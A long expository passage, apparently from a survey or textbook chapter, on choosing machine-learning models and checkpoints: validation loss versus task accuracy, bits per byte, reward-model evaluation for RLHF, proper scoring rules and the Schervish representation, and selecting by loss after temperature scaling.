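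Validation loss is reasonable for choosing between checkpoints trained on the same corpus, but it can easily misrank models trained on different ones. Even on the same corpus, the claim that architecture hardly matters holds better for average results than for single tasks. The smaller Mamba model has a higher validation loss than the Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu, 2.98 against 2.90, but a lower loss on ARC-Easy, 5.42 against 5.73. These are single checkpoints, and the difference might shrink with repeated training runs. Still, a developer who cares about a particular task should test the models on that task when their architectures differ.

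### Bits per byte

Two models' losses per token aren't comparable if the models divide text into tokens differently. The program that does this, the tokenizer, has a fixed vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used one tokenizer with about 128,000 entries and another with 50,257, so they measured loss in bits per byte when comparing the two:

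$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token} \times \text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes} \times \ln 2}.$$

The numerator is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole text, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The number of bytes depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model.

Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 2.8 per token. Another splits the passage into 200 tokens, and its model has a loss of 3.3 per token. The first model has a lower loss per token but a higher total loss, 700 compared with 660. In bits per byte, the scores are 1.01 and 0.95, so the second model predicts the passage better. For models that share a tokenizer, the conversion multiplies every loss on the same text by the same number, so it doesn't change their order.

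When losses were measured in bits per byte, changing the tokenizer moved the curves only slightly. Some publicly available models deviated from the curves, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest the reason might be these models' different network design, in which the first and last layers share weights. Bits per byte makes losses comparable across tokenizers, but it doesn't correct for differences in training corpora.

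### From loss to accuracy on a task

Developers often want to know how many questions a model will answer correctly, but loss predicts accuracy less closely than it predicts loss on other data. One reason is that weak models score near chance, so two models with quite different losses can both be right about 25% of the time on questions with four options. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, although its loss on the correct answers kept falling along the curve. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, as in the earlier example of diffusion language models.

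Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task results follow validation loss in a simple way. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that had reported predictable results. They counted a task as predictable if its results lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss, such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

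where y is the task result, x measures validation loss, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this criterion. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of deviation, whose consequences for choosing a model differ:

| Pattern | Task results as validation loss falls | Choosing by validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | improve along the fitted line | works |
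| Breakthrough | stay flat, then rise steeply | works only once the rise has begun |
| Noisy | improve with a lot of scatter | works only for large differences in loss |
| Trendless | show no pattern | gives no information |
| Nonmonotonic | improve over one range and worsen over another | picks the wrong model over part of the range |
| Inverse | get worse | picks the wrong model |

Validation loss probably ranks models correctly on more than 39% of tasks, because a breakthrough makes results hard to extrapolate but doesn't reverse the order of models. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another researcher might classify borderline tasks differently. But inverse and nonmonotonic results appeared in well-known benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a lower loss will improve results on a particular task.

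The choice of validation text can also change which pretraining corpus looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large corpus. They changed the validation text but kept the models and their answers the same. When they measured validation loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on text in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 did much better on HellaSwag than expected from their validation losses. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, switching the validation text reversed which group looked better at a given loss.

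Some of the irregular results may come from how researchers run the tests. CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one project and a nonmonotonic one in another that used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no clear trend in a project whose models had similar validation losses, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses. One version of a testing program contained wrong answers for the SIQA benchmark, so Lourie and colleagues left SIQA out of their analysis.

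Measuring loss on the task itself avoids some of these problems. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the relation between training loss and task accuracy differed across six pretraining corpora, but the relation between loss on the task's correct answers and accuracy was roughly the same for all six. Two models with equal task loss should therefore have similar accuracy whatever text they were trained on, although this was less clear when losses were high.

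### Chemical language models

A model can also get better at predicting the kind of data people will use it on without becoming more useful to them. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained models to fill in missing symbols in strings that represent molecules. They then adapted the models to predict 36 molecular properties, either by updating the whole network (fine-tuning) or by keeping it fixed and training only a linear layer on its internal features (linear probing).

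Pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters, more data or longer training. So did the loss on molecules from the downstream tasks, which means that unfamiliar molecules weren't the cause of poor predictions. Larger models also tended to predict the properties better. But in a run of four passes through the data, predictions after fine-tuning soon stopped improving, and predictions from linear probing tended to get worse. Results peaked before the first pass was complete.

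Under linear probing, 26 of the 36 tasks had a negative rank correlation between pretraining loss and downstream error across the checkpoints of this run. For most tasks, later checkpoints with lower loss tended to give worse predictions. The loss-to-loss law doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a model's loss on text, and the string that represents a molecule doesn't include its properties. The features that help a model fill in symbols may not be the ones a linear layer needs to predict a property.

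The result on 26 of the 36 tasks is strong evidence against choosing checkpoints by loss in this setting, but it is narrower than it sounds. The 17 checkpoints came from one run of a small model (4.87 million parameters), and 24 of the 36 tasks came from two quantum-chemistry datasets. Sagawa and Kojima also tried two alternatives to pretraining loss, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on the direction of its gradients, but neither reliably predicted downstream results. They recommend testing checkpoints on a small validation set from the target task.

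### Choosing pretraining text with small models

A developer can't rely on validation loss to choose between pretraining corpora, and training a large model on each would cost too much. Developers usually train small models on each corpus instead, and assume that the best corpus for small models is also best for a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 25 corpora. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models.

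For every pair of corpora, they checked whether small models' results predicted which corpus produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, as measured by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from 150-million-parameter models predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so computation grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% as much as the full one. Eight methods that extrapolated trends from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

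With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so getting 80% right still leaves about 60 in the wrong order. These mistakes matter little if most of those pairs are near-ties, but we can't tell from the percentage alone. Results also varied a lot between benchmarks. Small models predicted the winner on ARC-Easy with very little computation, but predicting it on BoolQ required partly trained models of the full size.

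Magnusson and colleagues also compared ways of scoring the small models. One alternative to accuracy is the average probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. For example, two models trained on different corpora might answer the same question. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the leading wrong answer 0.05, while the second gives them 0.04 and 0.05. Both models are wrong, so their accuracy is the same, but the second gives the correct answer twice the probability.

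For most small models, this probability predicted the better corpus at least as well as accuracy did. It raised the share of correct decisions from about chance to 80% on two programming benchmarks, but didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. With metrics of this kind, small runs using 0.01% of the full model's computation picked the better corpus more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and both programming ones. Accuracy tended to become the better predictor once the small runs used at least a tenth of the full model's computation, because by then the models were good enough for the comparison with wrong answers to matter.

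The average probability of the correct answer is not a proper score, because it rewards overconfidence. If one of two answers is right 60% of the time, reporting a probability of 0.6 for it gives an expected score of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, while reporting 1 gives 0.60. The metric would therefore be a poor choice for judging whether a model's probabilities are reliable. Here, though, the developer only needs to rank the corpora correctly, which an improper metric can do.

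A good metric for this purpose also has to differ more between corpora than between training runs on the same corpus. Even for 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on most tasks could have a standard deviation across random seeds of up to two points for some corpora. Magnusson and colleagues found that the more predictable benchmarks tended to have low noise or a wide spread of scores. Using the answer probability as the metric often reduced the noise or widened the spread.

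### Reward models

Reward models are trained by log loss on one set of answers and then used on another set that they help to create. A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score, r, meant to reflect how much people would like it. Its training data are pairs of answers in which somebody has marked one as better. For prompt x, preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

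This is ordinary log loss for predicting which answer people prefer. Developers usually validate the reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. They then use the reward model to improve a language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the reward model selects one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm such as PPO repeatedly adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. These adjustments change the language model's answers, so the reward model's target distribution changes throughout training.

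In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's validation accuracy predicts the quality of the language model it is used to improve. Human preferences aren't available as a formula, so they trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as a stand-in for those preferences. They then used each of the other nine to improve a language model and recorded what share of the possible gain each achieved, as scored by the stand-in.

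Across these combinations, the rank correlation between accuracy and the language model's quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this relation weak, although a developer would still do better using accuracy than ignoring it. More seriously, reward models with similar accuracy produced language models of quite different quality. With PPO, the most accurate reward model did about as well as one that always ranked second of the nine.

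The validation data also affected the correlation. Rewriting more of the validation prompts steadily weakened the correlation for PPO. Collecting more answers per prompt helped, even for the same annotation budget, but using answers written by the language model that would later be trained didn't consistently help. The experiment was artificial, which limits these conclusions. The ten reward models came from the same base model and differed mainly in random label noise, and PPO ran without the usual penalty for moving far from the original language model.

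#### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but RLHF also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers the language model currently tends to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this lower bound becomes ten times as long.

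An invented example with three possible answers shows how a perfectly accurate reward model can have low variance:

| Answer | How often the language model gives it | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 10% | 1.00 | 1 |
| mediocre | 89% | 0.99 | −1 |
| bad | 1% | −1.00 | 0 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B scores the bad answer above the mediocre one. But A gives nearly the same score to the two answers that the language model usually gives, and its reward variance is 0.04, compared with 0.37 for B. In a simple model with one adjustable logit per answer, the training signal on an answer's logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the good answer, that signal is 0.003 with A and 0.18 with B, about 60 times as much. Both reward models use the full range from −1 to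 1, so scale alone doesn't explain the difference.

Validation log loss can detect this problem, but only on suitable pairs. If each of the three pairs counts equally, A has the lower log loss, 0.31 compared with 0.58. If the pairs occur as often as they would among the language model's own answers, nine in ten compare the good answer with the mediocre one, and B has the lower log loss, 0.24 compared with 0.63. A would still have the higher accuracy, 100% compared with 91%. This may partly explain why Wen and colleagues gained so little from measuring accuracy on the trained model's own answers, though an example with three invented answers can't establish that.

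Which reward model is better also depends on the language model. If the language model gave the bad answer 89% of the time and the mediocre one 1% of the time, A would have the higher variance, 0.39 compared with 0.10. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so no single ranking of reward models can identify the best one for every language model.

The proofs that one reward model trains a language model faster than another assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every possible answer, which real language models don't have. But experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, a substitute reward model with higher variance worked better than the true reward. Accuracy still matters, because a reward model that ranks many answers wrongly can lead the language model towards answers that score well but people dislike.

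*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, led to a similar conclusion. Accuracy on it strongly predicted performance in best-of-n sampling, but high accuracy was necessary, not sufficient, for good performance in RLHF. For RLHF, the paper advises developers to use the top-ranked model's training recipe in their own setup rather than just download the model.

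## When is a proper scoring rule the right criterion?

A proper scoring rule is the right criterion when people will act on a model's probabilities and their decision thresholds vary or may change later. If they will use only the predicted labels, and both kinds of error are equally harmful, accuracy measures what matters to them.

Many decisions depend on whether a probability passes some threshold. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of an airline deciding whether to cancel a flight based on the weather forecast, and a doctor who must act at once when a patient's risk passes 80%. The laboratory in the opening section refers a patch to a pathologist when the probability reaches 10%. Other users want the probability itself. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that two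 public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, score participants by the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) point out in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* that a classifier can have the highest possible accuracy and arbitrarily bad calibration. Their example is a classifier that always picks the most probable label and reports it with certainty. If a patch had a 30% chance of tumour, this classifier would report a 0% chance, so the laboratory would not refer the patch.

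A developer who knows the decision threshold and expects it to stay fixed can use a simpler metric than a proper score, the average loss from decisions made at that threshold. The model then only has to put cases on the correct side of it. Proper scores become useful when several thresholds matter because, for binary outcomes, the Schervish representation expresses them as weighted combinations of the losses at different thresholds.

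### The Schervish representation

Suppose a user acts whenever the predicted probability p exceeds a threshold t, and that a false alarm has a loss of t and a missed case a loss of 1 − t. These losses are right for that threshold because, if the true probability is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)t from acting and q(1 − t) from not acting, so acting has the lower expected loss exactly when q is above t. At the laboratory's threshold of 10%, the loss is 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a missed tumour, which is the nine-to-one ratio from the opening section.

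In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every proper score for two classes is a weighted average (strictly, a weighted sum) of these decision losses over all thresholds. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, write the loss for a report p as

$$L(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad L(p,0)=\int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt,$$

where L(p, 1) applies if the event happens, L(p, 0) applies if it doesn't, and w(t) is the weight on threshold t. If a patch contains tumour and the model reports 0.4, users with thresholds below 0.4 refer it and lose nothing. Users with higher thresholds miss it, so the first integral runs from 0.4 to 1.

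Such a score is proper because reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss at every threshold, and therefore minimizes the weighted sum of those losses. The score is strictly proper if w is positive on every interval of thresholds, because any false report then leads to wrong decisions for some users whose thresholds have positive weight.

Setting w(t) = 2 gives the Brier score, since the first integral becomes (1 − p)². Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives log loss, since the first integral becomes the integral of 1/t from p to 1, which is −ln p.

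| Score | Weight w(t) | Total weight on thresholds of 1–10% | Total weight on thresholds of 45–55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 everywhere | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Error rate | all at t = 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. Log loss gives six times as much weight to thresholds between 1% and 10%, or between 90% and 99%, as to those between 45% and 55%. The weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, which is why one confident error can increase log loss so much.

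Accuracy puts all its weight on a decision threshold of 50%, so it isn't strictly proper. That threshold suits users for whom a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad. A developer who selects by accuracy chooses the best model for those users, but others may be better off with a different model.

### Two models that trade places

The criteria can disagree in the Gaussian setting from the section on rising target loss. As before, s sets how confident a model is in its score u, and half of the patches contain tumour. Model A separates the classes slightly better, with means of ±1.5, and has s = 3. Model B has means of ±1.4 and s = 1.5. The shift halves both models' means.

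| | A, ID data | B, ID data | A, target | B, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 91.9% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| Log loss | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

A does better than B on every metric on ID data. On the target, A still has higher accuracy, but B has lower log loss and a slightly lower Brier score.

On the target, A has lower decision loss than B at thresholds between about 26% and 74%, and B has lower loss outside that range. Accuracy depends only on the 50% threshold, so it favours A. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally and gives the two models nearly equal scores. Log loss puts more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%, where B does better.

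The laboratory's threshold of 10% is in the region where B performs better. The next table gives the expected results for 10,000 target patches, treating each missed tumour as equivalent to nine false alarms.

| Policy | Tumours missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use model A | 346 | 2,465 | 5,579 |
| Use model B | 76 | 3,889 | 4,573 |
| Refer every patch | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

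The laboratory should prefer B, because A is so overconfident on the target data that the laboratory would do better to refer every patch than to rely on A. A user who sorts patches into two groups and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should prefer A. Anyone with enough labelled target data to recalibrate A should also prefer it, because it separates the classes better than B.

A proper score computed on ID data would not have helped the laboratory. A beats B there on log loss, the Brier score and even the decision loss at the 10% threshold, which is about 1,680 for A and 2,720 for B. B does better on the target largely by luck. Its s is 1.5, which makes it underconfident on ID data, where the best value is 2.8, but the shift lowers the best value to 1.4.

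### How label shift and error costs change the weighting

A developer can calculate how some shifts change the relevant thresholds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) considers label shift in medicine. A hospital that knows a disease's prevalence, the share of its patients who have it, can correct a model's probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the predicted odds by a constant. The hospital would make the same decisions if it left the probabilities alone and adjusted the threshold to match.

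Take a model that gives correct probabilities for data in which half the patches contain tumour, and a laboratory that refers at a corrected probability of 10%:

| Share of patches with tumour | The laboratory refers when the original probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 92% |

If prevalence will be between 1% and 5%, only thresholds between 68% and 92% on the original scale matter. This range also depends on how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm. If they were equally bad, the range would be 95% to 99%.

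Flores and colleagues use this link to reinterpret the standard metrics. Log loss corresponds to average accuracy over all possible prevalences, with equal weight on equal steps in log-odds. Flores and colleagues agree with earlier critics that this range is far too wide for clinical use, since it includes diseases that affect one person in a billion. AUROC also corresponds to an average of accuracy over prevalences when the model is calibrated. Its problem is that the model's own scores determine the weight on each prevalence, so the AUROCs of two models can average over different populations.

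Their alternative is a clipped log score. A developer asks clinicians for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence and for a threshold that reflects how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. The score averages the model's net benefit between those prevalences, again with equal weight on equal steps in log-odds, so prevalences between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 count about as much as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Net benefit gives one point for each sick patient identified and, at a threshold of 10%, a ninth of a point for each healthy patient cleared. Clipping gives the same score to all predictions beyond the same end of the relevant range. In the laboratory's case, original probabilities of 0.95 and 0.999 both lead to a referral at every plausible prevalence, so a wrong prediction of 0.999 is penalized no more than one of 0.95.

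Flores and colleagues tested their approach on predictions of death in hospital, using the public part of an intensive-care dataset. AUROC was clearly higher for African American patients than for white patients, but accuracy at equal prevalence was consistently lower. The model was better at separating African American patients who died from those who survived, but it was badly miscalibrated for them, which AUROC doesn't measure. African American patients made up only about a tenth of the data, and about one patient in ten died, so the researchers don't claim that the difference holds in the full dataset.

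The method assumes that sick patients look the same in both places. A new stain violates this assumption. Halving the means in the Gaussian example does too, so reweighting the ID data to a new prevalence would not have revealed that A was overconfident. Reweighting can also make the score noisy, because if the validation set contains few patients of a kind that will be common later, each of them gets a large weight.

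### Proper scores can rank the same models differently

Using a proper score still requires choosing how to weight the decision thresholds. If one model has the lower decision loss at every threshold, it does better on every proper score. If the models' loss curves cross, as they do for A and B, the ranking depends on the weights.

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives conditions under which all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way. One forecaster must have all the information the other has, both must use models of the correct form, and neither model may contain errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on the score. Two networks trained on finite data will violate at least the last condition.

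In one of Patton's simulations, two methods forecast the distribution of daily stock returns, in which large losses are more common than large gains. One method fits a normal distribution to the past 100 days, which has the wrong shape but only one number to estimate. The other uses the past 100 returns as the forecast distribution, which is flexible but noisy. Patton scored both with a weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS adds up the squared error of the predicted probability that the outcome will be at most z, over all values of z. The normal distribution scored better when both tails had equal weight, but the past returns scored better when the weights emphasized large losses. Both versions are proper, so an investor worried about crashes and one interested in typical days could reasonably choose different methods.

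Merkle and Steyvers found that proper scores can also rank human forecasters differently. They used three proper scores to rank ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The Brier score and log loss rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.15. The person who came third by the Brier score came last by log loss, because they often gave extreme probabilities and were sometimes wrong. With 21 questions, one or two bad answers can determine a person's log loss, so the correlation might be higher with more questions.

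In a larger comparison of 624 people, the average of everyone's forecasts beat 519 of them (83%) by the Brier score, but only 333 (53%) by a proper score with most of its weight on low thresholds. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that then happened. The second score is arguably better for a user who needs early warning of rare events, and under that score the average's advantage over individual forecasters largely disappears.

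Merkle and Steyvers drew both weightings from the beta family, in which w(t) is proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). When α and β are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β concentrates the weight around it. The score in the second comparison had α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, for an average threshold of about 10%. Merkle and Steyvers advise choosing the average threshold first, based on the relative severity of the two errors. When it was between 20% and 80%, the choice of α + β made little difference to their rankings.

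This advice helps less with very confident models. Log loss is the limiting case in which α and β are both zero. Like the Brier score, it treats the two kinds of error symmetrically, yet these two scores produced the correlation of 0.15. A developer who has settled the costs should still decide how much weight to give errors at extreme probabilities.

Patton recommends announcing the exact scoring function before anyone makes a forecast, so that forecasters can fit their imperfect models to it. Developers can similarly choose a training loss that fits the evaluation criterion. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) trained deep networks with Beta losses, which are intended for uncertain error costs, and report lower misclassification costs than with ordinary log loss. Accuracy also improved, which surprised them.

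### Averaging over many datasets

Developers who test models on many datasets at once, such as the sales of thousands of products, must also choose how to combine the results. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) compares the two usual methods. One is to divide each series' score by a measure of its scale and average the scaled scores. The other is to rank the models on each series and average the ranks. The paper favors the mean scaled score and includes an experiment on about 30,000 series from the M5 sales-forecasting competition.

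An invented example shows what can go wrong with ranks:

| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.00 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| Model D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

Lower is better throughout. C wins by rank because it is very slightly better on two series, although it is three times as bad on the other. A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper if the weights are positive and don't depend on the forecasts. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) uses this standard result for forecasts at several places or times. The result doesn't cover ranks, because they are not a weighted sum of scores.

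The choice of scaling can also affect the order of models, and there is no agreed way to scale scores. According to a 2023 Real World Data Science summary of work by the statisticians David Bolin and Jonas Wallin, the size of the CRPS depends on how variable an observation is, so volatile periods can dominate its average. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem, but in many cases a few outliers can distort it. Bolin and Wallin suspect that no score avoids both problems. Developers who average validation scores over several hospitals face the same choice.

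### When nobody knows the final metric

Sometimes developers have to choose a model before they know how others will judge it. *Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty* (Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2007) gives the example of a marketing department that requests a model to find the most promising 10% of customers, then has its budget cut and contacts only 5%.

To find a safe choice for such cases, they trained about 2,000 models on each of 11 two-class problems, using ten methods from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. They put nine metrics, including accuracy, AUROC, F1 and log loss, on a common scale. They then used each metric to select a model on a small validation set and measured that model's selection regret on another metric.

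With only 100 or 200 validation cases, selecting by log loss gave lower regret for every final metric than selecting by any other metric, including the final metric itself. With 1,000 cases, AUROC and root-mean-square error (the square root of the Brier score) did about as well as log loss on average, while accuracy and F1 remained less reliable. However, when F1 was the final metric and there was enough validation data, selecting by F1 worked best.

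Sampling noise is a plausible reason. With 100 cases, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, and many models will tie or nearly tie. Log loss also uses the confidence of each prediction, so it can separate models that make the same number of errors. Skalak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two more specific explanations: log loss corresponds to maximum-likelihood estimation, and its heavy penalty for large errors is useful when data are scarce.

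*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) provides related evidence from training. It studies assessors, which are models that predict how well another AI system will do on a given case before that system runs. An assessor can learn to predict the metric its users care about, or learn to predict a different one and convert the result. With two classes, the conversion loses no information for a single case. For example, if a system gives the true class a probability of 0.8, its logarithmic score is −0.22 and its quadratic score (a version of the Brier score in which higher is better) is 0.92, and either score determines the other.

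Across twenty regression and classification problems with tabular data, assessors (models that predict another model's score) did not always work best when trained on the target metric itself. Assessors trained on the logarithmic score were useful for predicting the quadratic and spherical scores, which are also proper. This supports using log loss as a stand-in for other proper scores. The support is only indirect, because the experiment tested what an assessor should learn to predict, not which of several finished models a developer should choose.

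Skalak's validation and test cases came from the same distribution, so the experiment shows that log loss works well with small samples but doesn't show whether it does under distribution shift. The researchers also recalibrated every model before comparing them. When they skipped this step, selecting by accuracy or AUROC often produced models with very poor log loss, since neither metric measures calibration.

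## Can ranking and calibration be selected separately?

Ranking and calibration can be selected separately on a single distribution. A developer can pick the model that separates the classes best, whatever its confidence, and then correct the confidence. When the data change, the developer has to refit the correction, preferably with labels from the target distribution. The choice of model also depends on an assumption that the main studies of this approach did not test.

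### Splitting a proper score in two

Let f(X) be a model's predicted probabilities for the input X, and write the label Y as a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Let C = E[Y | f(X)], which gives the label frequencies among all cases with the same prediction. If 70% of the patches marked 0.9 contain tumour, the tumour entry of C is 0.7 for those patches. The expected value of a proper score ℓ is then

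$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X),C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

Here e(C) is the expected loss from reporting C itself, and d(f(X), C) is the extra loss from reporting f(X) instead. With p for the reported probabilities and i for the class, the two terms are:

| Score | Calibration term d(p, C) | Refinement term e(C) |
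|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Σ Cᵢ ln(Cᵢ/pᵢ) | −Σ Cᵢ ln Cᵢ |
| Brier score | Σ (pᵢ − Cᵢ)² | Σ Cᵢ(1 − Cᵢ) |

Suppose a model gives half of the patches a tumour probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and tumours occur in 70% of the first half and 30% of the second. Its log loss is 0.765, of which 0.154 is calibration error and 0.611 is refinement error. Its Brier score, in the two-class form (p − y)², is 0.25, of which 0.04 is calibration error and 0.21 is refinement error. Gruber extends a closely related decomposition to tasks other than classification.

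Berta and colleagues proved that the refinement error is also the lowest expected loss that post-processing can reach:

$$\mathbb{E}[e(C)] = \min_g\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)],$$

where g is any function that turns one prediction into another. The reason is short. Post-processing has to treat all cases with the same prediction alike, and because the score is proper, the best single report for such a group is its label frequencies, C. The calibration error is therefore exactly what the best post-processing would save. In the example, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3 lowers the log loss to 0.611, and multiplying the logits by 0.386 does precisely that.

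They also show that post-processing leaves the refinement error unchanged as long as it never merges two different predictions. Temperature scaling with a positive factor meets this condition, so a developer can leave calibration until the end of training without increasing the refinement error.

### Choosing by the loss after scaling

This suggests a simple way to choose a checkpoint:

1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation data.
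2. Record the validation loss after scaling.
3. At the end of the run, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss.
4. Recalibrate that checkpoint.

In the Gaussian setting from earlier sections, this can change which checkpoint is chosen. Suppose an early checkpoint has means of ±1.4 and is calibrated, which gives an ID log loss of 0.20. A later one separates the classes better, with means of ±1.5, but is twice as confident as it should be, so its log loss is 0.21. Selecting on validation loss would keep the early checkpoint. After scaling, the losses are 0.20 and 0.17, so the method keeps the later one.

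Berta and colleagues tested the method on photographs, using two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet. They trained each network ten times on each dataset, for 300 epochs each time, and held back 10% of the training images for validation. One of the datasets, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers. The table gives the average log loss on test images after they applied temperature scaling to every chosen checkpoint.

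| Network and dataset | Chosen by log loss | By Brier score | By accuracy | By log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
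| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The gain over ordinary validation loss is clearest on CIFAR-100, at just over 3% for both networks, and there is essentially none on SVHN. The method improves the probabilities more reliably than the predicted labels. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at about 73% on CIFAR-100.

They also used 196 tabular datasets, with boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. For each data split, they tried 30 random settings and used the validation score to choose both the setting and the stopping point. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, choosing by the loss after scaling lowered the test loss on most of them. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after scaling, presumably because accuracy depends on predictions at only one threshold. Results on smaller datasets were too noisy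 to tell which method was better.

#### Fitting and scoring on the same data

The method fits the temperature and scores the result on the same validation cases, which makes the score too optimistic. The problem would be severe with a flexible enough correction. If every validation case had a different prediction, an unrestricted function g could map each prediction to the correct label and reach a loss of zero for any model.

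A temperature is a single number, so fitting it is much less likely to overfit. Berta and colleagues compared their method with a five-fold version, which fitted the temperature on four-fifths of the validation data and scored it on the rest, and found that the two worked about equally well. The benefit of their method became apparent at about 1,600 validation cases, and they warn that it is more sensitive to overfitting on smaller sets. Isotonic regression can fit any increasing curve, so it corrects more kinds of miscalibration but overfits more easily.

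When a checkpoint has perfect validation accuracy, raising the scaling factor always lowers the validation loss. The best factor is therefore infinite, and every such checkpoint appears to have no refinement error. To prevent this, the method mixes the scaled probabilities with the uniform distribution, which gets a small weight of 1/(n + 1) for n validation cases.

#### Why the two errors reach their minimum at different times

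Berta and colleagues studied this mathematically for logistic regression on two Gaussian classes. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the model separates the classes, which they call its expertise. The length of the vector determines the model's confidence. Refinement error depends only on expertise. Calibration error is zero when confidence equals expertise, but training does not guarantee that they are equal.

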